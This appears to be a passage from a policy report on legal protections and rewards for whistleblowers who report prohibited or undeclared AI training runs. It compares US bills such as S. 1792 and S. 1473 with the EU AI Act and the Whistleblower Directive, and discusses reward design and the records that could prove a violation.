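Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the strongest of the proposals, but they find the same gaps in all of them. The bills would make a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable against someone who has made a protected report, though companies could still write such agreements. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in March 2026 that even a void agreement can discourage reports. Sayidali and colleagues propose copying the SEC's rule against agreements that silence whistleblowers. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

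The bills also leave out testers whom the developer does not pay. Many outside evaluators examine models under unpaid partnerships. S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower, so it would forbid an evaluator's own organization to punish her but would let the AI developer cut off her access to its models. Senators Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained of a similar problem with Sarbanes-Oxley, saying that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the law had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later widened the law.

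Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This would cover invited testers but not researchers who probe a model without permission. Unpaid testers would need a different remedy, because double back pay would give them nothing. A court might order the developer to restore their access, since S. 1792 allows "any other appropriate remedy".

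The third gap is that S. 1792 doubles "back pay" without saying whether that includes shares, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with roughly half in equity. A company might also threaten shares that an employee has already earned, as OpenAI did in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign its exit agreement.

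The engineer in the earlier example stood to lose $4 million, including $1 million in salary and $1 million in unvested shares. Doubling only her salary would give her $2 million, half of her loss. Doubling the shares as well would cover all of it. If she had a one in five chance of winning, including the shares would lower the reward she needs in order to report from $16.6 million to $14.2 million. The change is easy to make, but she would still need a large reward as long as she was unlikely to win.

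Gitau and colleagues also propose two changes to address weaknesses that more back pay would not fix. The first would deter retaliation directly, with fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue per violation. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $200 million, far more than it would owe the engineer. The second would treat the withdrawal of a foreign worker's visa sponsorship as retaliation and let her stay for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending.

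### Trade secrets, security and vague standards

Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry in mid-2025. They mention favorable reactions to AI whistleblower bills from innovation-minded commentators such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They still take seriously one business concern that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee steal technical secrets and hand them to a competitor. They respond that S. 1792 protects only reports to officials or within the company.

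S. 1792 protects people who report illegal conduct better than those who report lawful dangers, because it covers only a "lawful act". The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret to a government official in confidence only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law. An engineer who handed over a training log to show that a lawful run was dangerous would lack this immunity, and her company could argue that her disclosure was illegal. The immunity would cover her if the run broke a federal cap.

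A report of weak security can help thieves if it describes precisely how someone could steal a model. S. 1792 would let an insider send such a report to any member of Congress, and sets no rules for storing it. Few congressional offices could protect the report from a foreign intelligence service. Technical details would be safer with a single office that has secure systems, even if members of Congress could still receive reports.

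Employers could also object that nobody can know in advance which dangers are "substantial" or which responses are "appropriate". Such vagueness would be a serious flaw in a law governing how companies build models, but it matters less here because, as Bullock and Arnold point out, a company complies by not retaliating. If it is unsure whether a report qualifies, it can leave the employee alone. It may then hesitate to dismiss someone who deserves it, though it could still defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed them even without the report. The vagueness probably does more harm to whistleblowers, who have to guess whether their report qualifies before they make it.

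### What preemption would remove

S. 1792 contains no clause preempting (overriding) state law, but the House draft would bar states for three years from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those affected. The draft exempts laws of general applicability and rules about what happens once a model is in use.

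California's section 1102.5 and New York's general whistleblower law should therefore survive. SB 53's whistleblower section is at greater risk, though California could argue that it regulates employment rather than AI development. If that section did not survive, safety evaluators would lose the state's protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, along with the anonymous internal channel and the early injunction. If the state could not enforce SB 53, the general laws would also no longer cover reports of a breach of it. A Californian engineer could still rely on section 1102.5 when reporting a breach of the new federal duties.

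The draft would give a technician in a state with weak laws a federal claim, but a safety evaluator in California might lose a state one. The loss is clearer for development limits, because no state could impose its own cap on training during those three years, and the draft's federal duties mainly concern transparency and audits. Congress could pass the protections without the preemption, as a coalition of whistleblower groups urged in December 2025. But Obernolte has championed both, and supporters of preemption may be reluctant to give up protections that make their package more attractive.

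### Classified projects

Companies may also train models under secret government contracts, and S. 1792 has no provision for classified information. An engineer with a security clearance might commit a crime by describing such a project to a congressional aide who wasn't authorized to hear about it. Her report would then be unlawful, so she could lose the bill's protection and also go to prison. She could safely tell a supervisor with the right clearance, but that supervisor might be running the project.

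The government could also revoke a whistleblower's security clearance. S. 1792 restrains employers, and courts generally refuse to second-guess clearance decisions. Her company could then dismiss her because the job requires a clearance, without mentioning her report.

Federal employees can take many kinds of secret information to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within an agency. Neither S. 1792 nor the House draft names inspectors general as recipients, though a court might accept one as an "appropriate regulatory official". Gitau and colleagues would protect some disclosures to the public when official channels fail, but not disclosures of classified information. To hear from people on classified projects, Congress would have to name an office with cleared staff that these people could lawfully approach. It would also have to apply the development limit to those projects,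 or the people working on them would have no violation to report.

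## The EU AI Act and the Whistleblower Directive

While the American bills await a vote, the European Union already has a general whistleblower law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as financial services, product safety and nuclear safety. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models they run on. A single sentence in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of these breaches and to the people who make them.

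### Protection that depends on national law

The EU amended much of the AI Act shortly before that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Article 87 or its starting date.

National law creates more doubt. A directive sets the results that member states' laws must achieve, so an employee who sues a private company generally has to rely on her own country's statute. When the EU passed its Digital Markets Act in 2022 and its rules on crypto-assets in 2023, it added both to the list of laws in the Directive's annex. It did not add the AI Act, which relies on Article 87 alone. A country that copied the annex into its own statute may therefore need to amend that statute to ensure that its courts apply the protection.

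Koivula and Koch, who work for the non-profits Future of Life Institute and AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), wrote in mid-2025 that member states had not yet added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws, and they expected some to be late. They also cite a 2024 report by the European Commission, the EU's executive, which found that several countries' laws needed to cover breaches better and improve their measures against retaliation. An engineer in one of those countries could have weaker protection than the Directive requires.

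### Who can report, and what

The Directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through work. That includes employees, self-employed people, shareholders, directors, volunteers, unpaid trainees, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers and applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. The breach can be at another organization that the whistleblower deals with through work, so a data-center technician could report a customer.

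This list fills several of the gaps in the American laws. A self-employed tester, whom California leaves unprotected, would have a claim. The Directive also forbids companies to cancel a contract for services in retaliation, and it protects the organization that a whistleblower works for, so a developer could not lawfully drop a testing firm because one of the firm's evaluators had gone to the authorities. An unpaid evaluator who lost access to a model would have a less certain case, but the Directive defines retaliation broadly enough to include any unjustified harm in a work setting.

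The Directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. It lets whistleblowers report reasonable suspicions, attempts at concealment, and breaches that are "very likely to occur". A technician could therefore report a training run as soon as she had good reason to expect it to pass a legal cap. The American bill S. 1792 might not protect her if she reported the run before it passed the cap.

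To be protected, a whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. The Directive does not cover a danger that neither breaks a rule nor defeats a rule's purpose, though member states may extend their own laws to cover it.

### Where a report can go

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower within three months what they are doing about it. Member states must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation, but a whistleblower who goes straight to an authority is still protected. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the directive also protects people who report only to their managers.

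National authorities must also acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. An authority that lacks the power to handle a report must securely forward it to one that can, so reporting to the wrong office does less damage than it could in California. People who report to an EU body, such as the Commission, get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

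The Directive also protects a whistleblower who goes public if she has already told an authority and it took no appropriate action before the deadline for feedback. She can skip that step if she reasonably believes the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. She can also skip it if an authority is unlikely to act effectively, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is involved.

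An engineer whose company was about to release a model without checking whether it could help build a biological weapon might well meet the imminent-danger test. But she would risk a court later deciding that the danger was not imminent. Koivula and Koch note that member states have implemented this option differently, often as a last resort.

### If the employer retaliates

The Directive's rules on proof are more generous to whistleblowers than those of any American law described so far. The employee has to show that she reported and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal, a bad reference or blacklisting across the industry. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". Trevor Murray, by contrast, had to prove that his report contributed to his dismissal from UBS. The difference matters most to someone who reported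 anonymously and whose manager guessed who she was, because she doesn't have to prove that he suspected her, though the company could still argue that he didn't.

No contract or arbitration clause can waive these rights. A whistleblower is not liable for revealing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to think it was necessary to expose the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An engineer could copy a training log that her job allows her to open, but she could be liable if she broke into a colleague's account to get one.

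The Directive requires "full compensation" for the harm. If the engineer in the earlier example could count on that, she would report without any reward. But how much of her loss she could expect to recover would depend on her chance of winning and on how a national court valued shares in a private company. The Directive leaves both the procedure and the valuation to national law.

The Directive doesn't require anyone to pay rewards. Member states may offer financial help during legal proceedings, and they may treat whistleblowers better than it requires, so a country could create its own reward. States must penalize people who knowingly report false information, the safeguard that Buccirossi and colleagues recommend for reward programs.

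### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first channel in the world specifically for AI. AIWI advised the office on the tool's policies, so its praise is not fully independent.

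According to the European Commission, people can use the tool if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of the AI systems that the office supervises. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them check on progress and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are, which should help an investigator who needs to ask what a log file means. AIWI says that only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties.

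*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 working days whether the matter falls within its powers. It gives feedback on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines suit a continuing breach better than a short training run. If an engineer reported a 30-day run on its first day, the run could finish two months before the office had to give her that feedback. The office can act sooner, but none of the deadlines requires it to.

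The AI Office also has an ordinary complaint form, which would be the wrong choice for someone reporting an undeclared model. The European Commission says the form requires a name and contact details and does not accept complaints about breaches of the main duties on general-purpose models. The whistleblower tool does accept reports of such breaches, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

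The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the tool's use. For the first eight months, people who reported breaches of the AI Act could rely only on the office's promise of confidentiality, unless the breach also fell under an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety. Early figures might therefore be a poor basis for predicting how many people will use the tool now.

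### What an insider could report about training

The AI Act allows a company to train a model of any size if it meets the duties that apply to that model, so a whistleblower's report about training has to be about one of those duties.

The heaviest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. About 7,800 H100s running at half speed would reach that total in 30 days. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53 and ten times the cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. An insider could report at least four kinds of breach:

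- **No notification.** The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of the moment when it "becomes known that it will be met", in the wording that Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure* reproduces.
- **No risk assessment.** It must evaluate the model and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers.
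- **False documents.** If a company told the Commission that a model took 8 × 10^24 operations, a technician who knew that 16,000 H100s had run at half speed for 30 days could work out that the true figure was about 2 × 10^25.
- **Weak security.** Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a systemic-risk model has inadequate protection against cyberattack.

The notification duty is the best suited to reports from technicians and suppliers. The undeclared run on 80,000 H100s in the Californian example would pass 10^25 FLOP on its third day. Since the company booked those chips for a month, it must have known by the first day that it would cross the threshold. Its deadline for notifying the Commission would therefore fall no later than the end of the second week. The technician would not know whether anyone had notified the Commission, but the AI Office could check its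 own records in minutes.

Two other clauses make it unclear whether a company must notify the Commission before launching a model. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market, according to the text published by ETO, a technology research group. The duty to notify also falls on a "provider", which artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A company could argue that a training run is development, so it need not notify the Commission until launch. The Commission could reply that the duty applies once the company knows it will cross the threshold, and would be nearly pointless if it began only at launch, when training is already over. The Commission's reading seems better for a model that the company intends to sell in the EU, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

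The company's argument is stronger if it never intends to release the model. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a whistleblower could claim protection for reporting risks that arise only from the company's internal use of a model. This uncertainty is a serious weakness for detecting covert projects, because a developer that hides a training run may well never release the finished model.

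### What the AI Office can do with a tip

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Companies generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that went on the market before August 2025, so an insider's report about one of these older models may describe conduct that is not yet a breach.

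*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, including to the parameters and the computers that host it. The Commission can require the company to turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The regulation has no explicit provision for halting a training run, though its wording on urgent measures might be broad enough to allow it.

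The AI Office has weaker powers to search for a model that a company denies having. The July 2026 amendments let its officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but these powers cover AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model, rather than models themselves, and they apply only to premises in the EU. If a whistleblower reported a hidden cluster in Texas, the office could only ask the company for documents and rely on it to answer honestly.

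The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that break the rules intentionally or through negligence. The same maximum applies to companies that give false information or refuse access to a model. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Even a $600 million fine would deter a company that stood to gain $500 million only if the company thought it was very likely to be caught and punished. A start-up with almost no revenue would risk at most €15 million, even if it had raised billions from investors.

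The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and longer if it takes steps to investigate. An employee could therefore wait until she had changed jobs and still send a useful tip, although the model would already be trained by then.

Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal exchange with the company. This is a sensible way to correct an incomplete risk assessment, but it is a poor response to a tip about a concealed model because it warns the company while the company still holds the evidence.

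Whistleblowers also have to consider who may read their documents. If a case reaches the stage of preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who volunteers documents agrees to this access. The outside experts are not allowed to pass on what they read, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold or redact a document to protect the person who supplied it. Even so, an engineer who wants to stay anonymous is safer leaving out details that only she could have known.

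### One undeclared model, two engineers

Suppose an American developer with offices in San Francisco and Paris trains a model on those 80,000 H100s and sells access to it in Europe without notifying the Commission. An engineer in each office sends the AI Office the same evidence. Both can use the tool anonymously, and the AI Office can act on either report because the Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

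If the company identifies them and dismisses both, the Parisian, who has a French contract, can sue under the French law that implements the Directive. The company would have to prove that it had a good reason to dismiss her.

The San Franciscan has a Californian contract, so EU law does not protect her, as AIWI points out. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not help her either, because the AI Act is not an American law. She would do better to look for a violation of American law in the same facts. If the company had also broken its own published safety framework, she could report that to California's Attorney General. If it had misled its shareholders, AIWI suggests that she might qualify for protection by also reporting to the SEC. Otherwise, her only protection is to remain anonymous.

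Whether the Directive protects a worker can depend more on her contract than on where she works. Koivula and Koch think it covers both people who work outside the EU on an EU contract and people who work in the EU on a foreign contract. AIWI, however, describes the protection as limited to people whose contracts fall under EU law. A researcher whose company sent her to Paris on a Californian contract would therefore need a lawyer's opinion before relying on the Directive.

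If the developer instead kept the model for its own use, the AI Office might have no breach to pursue, whichever engineer reported it. The Parisian engineer could still argue that she had reasonable grounds to think the Act applied. French law also goes further than the Directive by protecting people who report a threat to the general interest, so she might keep her job even if the training had been legal.

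## Designing a reward for reports of prohibited training

None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU offers a reward, and the federal whistleblower bill S. 1792 would not create one. An insider who wants a reward today has to find some other violation in the same facts, usually a lie that led someone to hand over money.

### What existing programs could pay for now

The SEC could reward an engineer for reporting that their company had misled investors about its safety practices. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees of AI companies can use Dodd-Frank when a company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or soliciting investors. The law firm Debevoise, in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), lists SEC scrutiny of AI disclosures among the risks companies face and urges them to substantiate their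 claims.

Securities fraud rules also apply to private funding rounds, but a company that sells shares to the public has to keep telling investors far more. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so its staff may soon have many more company statements to compare with what they see at work. Suppose a listed developer told investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before its staff use it, and an engineer knew that one large model had skipped the tests. If the skipped tests would have mattered to investors, she could report the developer to the SEC, and she would receive between $5 million and $15 million from a $50 million sanction.

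An insider whose company deceived a federal customer could collect a reward under the False Claims Act. Suppose an agency bought access to a model for $40 million under a contract that required certain safety tests, and the company falsely certified that it had run them. The insider would have to show that the lie mattered to the government's decision to pay. If a court found the untested model worthless to the agency, triple damages would come to $120 million, and her share would be $18 million to $30 million if the government joined the case. If the court put the loss at a tenth of the price, her share would be $1.8 million to $3 million.

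Both programs pay people for reporting a company's lies, not for reporting the prohibited training itself. Companies may therefore respond to the threat of such cases by making their safety promises vaguer, which would leave insiders with less to report.

People who know about smuggled AI chips can also report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, which rewards tips about money laundering and sanctions violations. Both often accompany smuggling. But the *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that FinCEN can pay only after the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. Informants get no reward for a civil penalty imposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces American export controls.

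### The chip-export reward bill

The Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (S. 1473) would close that gap and is the closest thing in Congress to a reward for reporting prohibited training. It would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. Its sponsors, Mark Warner (D-Virginia) and Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota), modeled it on the SEC's program, according to Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

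The case for the bill is that BIS has little ability to detect violations. Lawfare describes how TechInsights, an independent research firm, noticed that a chip sold by the sanctioned Chinese company Huawei appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC then reported the violation, but it had already shipped millions of chips. IAPS puts the number at more than 2.9 million, obtained through front companies, and estimates that an informant could have earned $300 million if TSMC had paid a $1 billion fine. At least some people in the trade are willing to report violations. In March 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip.

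The bill improves on the SEC's program in several ways that would suit a limit on training:

- **No minimum fine.** The SEC pays only in cases worth more than $1 million. An earlier version of S. 1473 had the same threshold, but the version that the Senate passed has none.
- **Early tips.** Fines for attempts and conspiracies count toward a reward, and informants can report goods that someone is about to export.
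- **Deadlines.** BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a tip is credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. It would have to update the informant at least every 90 days. (The sponsors' announcement mentions 30 days, but the text that passed has 90.)
- **Penalties for lying.** An informant would have to submit her information under penalty of perjury to be paid, and BIS could bar anyone who had sent several tips that were not credible.

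Other parts of the bill would cause problems if Congress copied them. The Secretary of Commerce "may" pay a reward, so officials could refuse an informant who had met every condition, and the bill gives informants no right of appeal. The bill also offers rewards for tips that lead the government to confiscate property, but calculates the amount only as a share of a fine. Under a literal reading, an informant who led agents to a warehouse of smuggled chips would earn nothing if nobody paid a fine.

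The bill also repeats the mistake in Dodd-Frank that led Paul Somers to lose his case. It forbids employers to punish a whistleblower for reporting a violation internally, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Secretary. A court that followed the Supreme Court's ruling against Somers would probably hold that the bill does not protect an employee who had told only her manager.

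Penalties could also bring in too little money to fund rewards. According to IAPS, annual penalties for export violations since 2011 have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. Even if informants had been behind every case in a median year, they could have shared at most $8.7 million. Many smugglers are small resellers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where BIS has trouble collecting fines, and they may be unable to pay. IAPS replies that large server builders and distributors, many of them American, may also be breaking the rules. That is a reasonable answer for chips, but a weaker one for prohibited training if the most likely violators are new companies with borrowed hardware and no revenue.

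The Senate passed S. 1473 unanimously on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and, according to Congress Docket, held it at the desk rather than sending it to a committee. FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows that a House committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. An article that Senator Banks's office posted in July named three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defense bill, and S. 1473 was not one of them. If the House does not act before the new Congress begins in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

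### What a share of the fine would be worth

A legislature could add the usual reward of 10 to 30 percent of the fine to an existing AI law, but the size of the reward would depend almost entirely on the law's maximum fine. The table applies the formula to several fines described earlier and to an export violation, for which BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the sale. Only the export bill would actually pay a reward.

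| Violation | Maximum fine | 10% reward | 30% reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breach of California's SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act, start-up with little revenue | €15 million | €1.5 million | €4.5 million |
| House draft, 60 days of hiding a run from auditors | $60 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| Illegal export of $100 million worth of chips | $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |
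| EU AI Act, company with €20 billion in turnover | €600 million | €60 million | €180 million |

The EU reward for reporting a large company would be 600 times the Californian one, even if both informants reported the same conduct and took the same risk. This is because SB 53 sets a flat maximum penalty, while the EU's maximum rises with the company's size.

Without legal protection, the engineer in the earlier example would need an expected reward of $1.9 million to have a reason to report. A $300,000 reward would be too small even if she were certain to receive it. A reward of €180 million, or 30 percent of the maximum penalty, would be enough if she had slightly more than a 1 percent chance of collecting it (treating a euro as a dollar). But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the company paid 5 percent of it, or €30 million, a 30 percent reward would be €9 million, and she would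 need at least a 21 percent chance of collecting it.

The EU figure may also be too high. In the model by Buccirossi and colleagues, if courts wrongly convict 10 percent of innocent companies that are accused, a reward above $38 million leads people to make false accusations. At $180 million, courts would have to keep that error rate below about 2 percent to prevent this. A cap would reduce the danger. The engineer needed $19 million without protection, so on these figures a cap between $20 million and $35 million looks reasonable. This range is only a rough guide, because the two models rest on different assumptions and most of the inputs are invented. But it suggests that neither California's fines nor the EU's would produce a sensible reward without adjustment.

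### A share of the fine or a fixed sum

A law that punishes prohibited training by shutting down the project or imprisoning the people who ordered it might produce no fine to share with the whistleblower. The government would then have to pay the reward as a fixed sum from a public fund.

A fixed sum has some advantages even where fines exist. The office could pay the engineer once inspectors had confirmed that the run took place, rather than waiting until a court had imposed a penalty and the company had paid it. If that raised her chance of being paid from 10 percent to 30 percent, the reward she needs would fall from $19 million to about $6.3 million. A fixed sum also removes one reason to delay reporting, because the reward doesn't grow while the run continues. The legislature could also reduce the sum for each week she knew about the run and didn't report it.

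The main danger is that people would stage violations to report them. IAPS considers this highly unlikely under the chip-export bill, because the reward comes out of the penalty the wrongdoer pays. A reward paid from a public fund lacks that safeguard. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a thousand of them running at half speed would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 24 days for about $1.2 million. A group could set up a shell company, carry out the illegal run, and have a friend report it for a $20 million reward. If the only sanction were a shutdown order, the group would lose nothing it wanted to keep. A fixed reward therefore makes sense only alongside a penalty that people cannot escape by using a shell company, such as prison for those who ordered the run, and a rule that denies payment to anyone who planned it.

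The government could instead pay a share of the value of the confiscated hardware. If an H100 sold for $25,000, a thousand would be worth $25 million, and a 30 percent share would be $7.5 million. This would deter groups from staging violations to collect the reward, since they would forfeit more than they collected. But many developers rent their chips, and a government could hardly confiscate them from a cloud company that didn't know what its customer was doing.

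The best arrangement is probably a combination, for example 30 percent of any fine up to a cap, with a guaranteed minimum from a public fund if inspectors confirm a serious violation. Paying $20 million for each of five confirmed violations a year would cost $100 million. That is a lot for an enforcement agency (the BIS budget for fiscal 2025 was $191 million) but little compared with the harm that advocates of a ban want to prevent.

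The guaranteed minimum would need a precise trigger. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting people who disclose dangers to public safety, public health or national security, however the danger arises. That broad definition suits a law against retaliation, which only requires employers not to punish the person who reports. It would be a poor basis for paying out $20 million of public money, because officials and informants would argue over how dangerous a model was. A training run that used more operations than the law allows would be a better trigger because it is far easier to confirm.

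### What else the program would need

Beri and Baker end their study of 30 whistleblowers with ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office:

1. Pay informants a large percentage of the sanction.
2. Set sanctions high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively.
4. Offer witness protection to informants who face threats of violence.
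5. Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect informants' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process its tips.
8. Publicize the program through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example by having officials and industry leaders endorse it.
10. Consider a separate service that advises people who are thinking about reporting.

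Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. Their list is sensible, but it comes from cases in which speed mattered less than it would with prohibited training. At least 67 percent of their whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, which was soon enough to matter because the wrongdoing typically went on for about three years. An insider who took three months to decide would be too late to stop most training runs.

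Training and advice may therefore matter more than their place near the end of the list suggests. An engineer who already knows the legal cap, the address of the office and the name of a lawyer can report within days. Beri and Baker propose that the advisers help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation, which is hard to do alone when the rule concerns a model's abilities. The advisers would have to avoid sharing these conversations with the investigators, since few people will ask a hypothetical question if asking it amounts to filing a tip.

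Beri and Baker also warn against introducing very high sanctions and rewards all at once, because AI companies might cite a generous program to argue against audits. They suggest governments could expand the program gradually. This is good advice for duties to publish safety documents, where a missed violation does limited harm, but it is less convincing for a ban, since the first prohibited run that goes unreported might be the one the ban was meant to prevent.

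### Accomplices, auditors and managers

A program that excluded everyone who took part in the prohibited training would lose many of its best witnesses. But the chip-export bill is too lenient. It bases the size of a reward on accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness, and nothing in it reduces the payment to someone who helped to break the law. The False Claims Act has a better rule, under which an accomplice's share can be reduced or denied.

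For prohibited training, the law could pay engineers who carried out instructions and exclude those who ordered the run or designed the concealment. It could also give immunity to the first participant to report. In the earlier example, immunity lowered the reward an accomplice needs from $25 million to $15 million. It would be hard to separate leaders from followers in a team of six people who made every decision together, and in that case it may be worth paying someone who doesn't deserve it.

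At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were executives, presumably because executives know more. Barring all executives from rewards would discourage reports from the people who see the whole budget, while the engineers below them may each know about only one part of the run. The law could instead exclude only executives who had authority to stop the run and did not use it.

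Auditors are already paid to find violations, so Beri and Baker suggest that they may not need a reward. A reward also tempts them to leave a violation out of the audit and report it to the government for money. The chip-export bill excludes compliance staff and internal auditors from rewards, with exceptions. One applies when 120 days have passed since they told their supervisor or a senior official at the company, but many training runs are shorter than that. Another applies when a report is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", a phrase borrowed from rules meant to protect investors. A law on AI training should refer to harm to the public instead, and should let an auditor go to the authorities within days if the company has not stopped the run.

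It might be better still to give auditors and outside evaluators a legal duty to report, a penalty for silence and strong protection, but no reward. In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, penalties for silence raised reporting more than rewards did. Such penalties are also easier to enforce against auditors and evaluators, because their signed reports show what they examined.

Another flaw in the chip-export bill's exceptions is that they apply to people who obtained their information through a crime as well as to auditors. IAPS noticed this in an earlier draft, and it remains in the Senate's text. An employee who broke into a colleague's account, gave the files to the company's lawyer and waited 120 days could still be paid.

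### Records that could prove a violation

A tip is much more useful if it identifies a specific record than if it only describes a suspicious project. Insiders in different jobs see different records, and no single record is complete proof.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who else may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | How many chips managers assigned to a project, and for how long | Whether the run took place | Finance and planning staff |
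| Job log | When a job started and stopped, and which chips it used | What the job computed, if its name is misleading | The cloud company |
| Training log | How much data the model processed, and how its errors fell | Whether someone edited the file | Usually nobody outside the team |
| Invoice | How many chip-hours a customer bought | Whether the chips trained a model or served users | The seller, the bank |

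An allocation is especially valuable because managers approve it before training starts. If a spreadsheet reserves a thousand H100s for 30 days, an official can calculate that the planned run would exceed 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at half speed.

The other records allow two independent estimates of a run's size. An invoice for 720,000 chip-hours at half speed implies about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. For the most common kind of language model, the total is also roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A training log that shows 35 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens therefore implies 6 × 35 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.26 × 10^24 operations. If the two estimates agree, a forger would have had to falsify both records consistently. If the log implies a tenth of the operations that the chips could have performed,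 either the chips were also doing other work or someone has altered a file.

The last column of the table matters most to an investigator, because demanding a training log from the developer warns the developer. An authority with the legal power can first ask the cloud company for the job log, the seller for the delivery records and the electricity supplier for the meter readings, and order them to keep the requests confidential. A thousand H100s at full power use about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, or around 500 megawatt-hours over a month, which is more than a building that supposedly contains offices should use.

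Officials should be careful about asking the informant for more evidence. She can hand over what her job lets her see, but if they tell her to search a colleague's files, an American court may treat that as a government search and exclude the evidence. She might also lose her protection or her reward if she breaks the law. It is safer to ask her where a record is and who keeps it, so that investigators can get a warrant or a formal demand for it.

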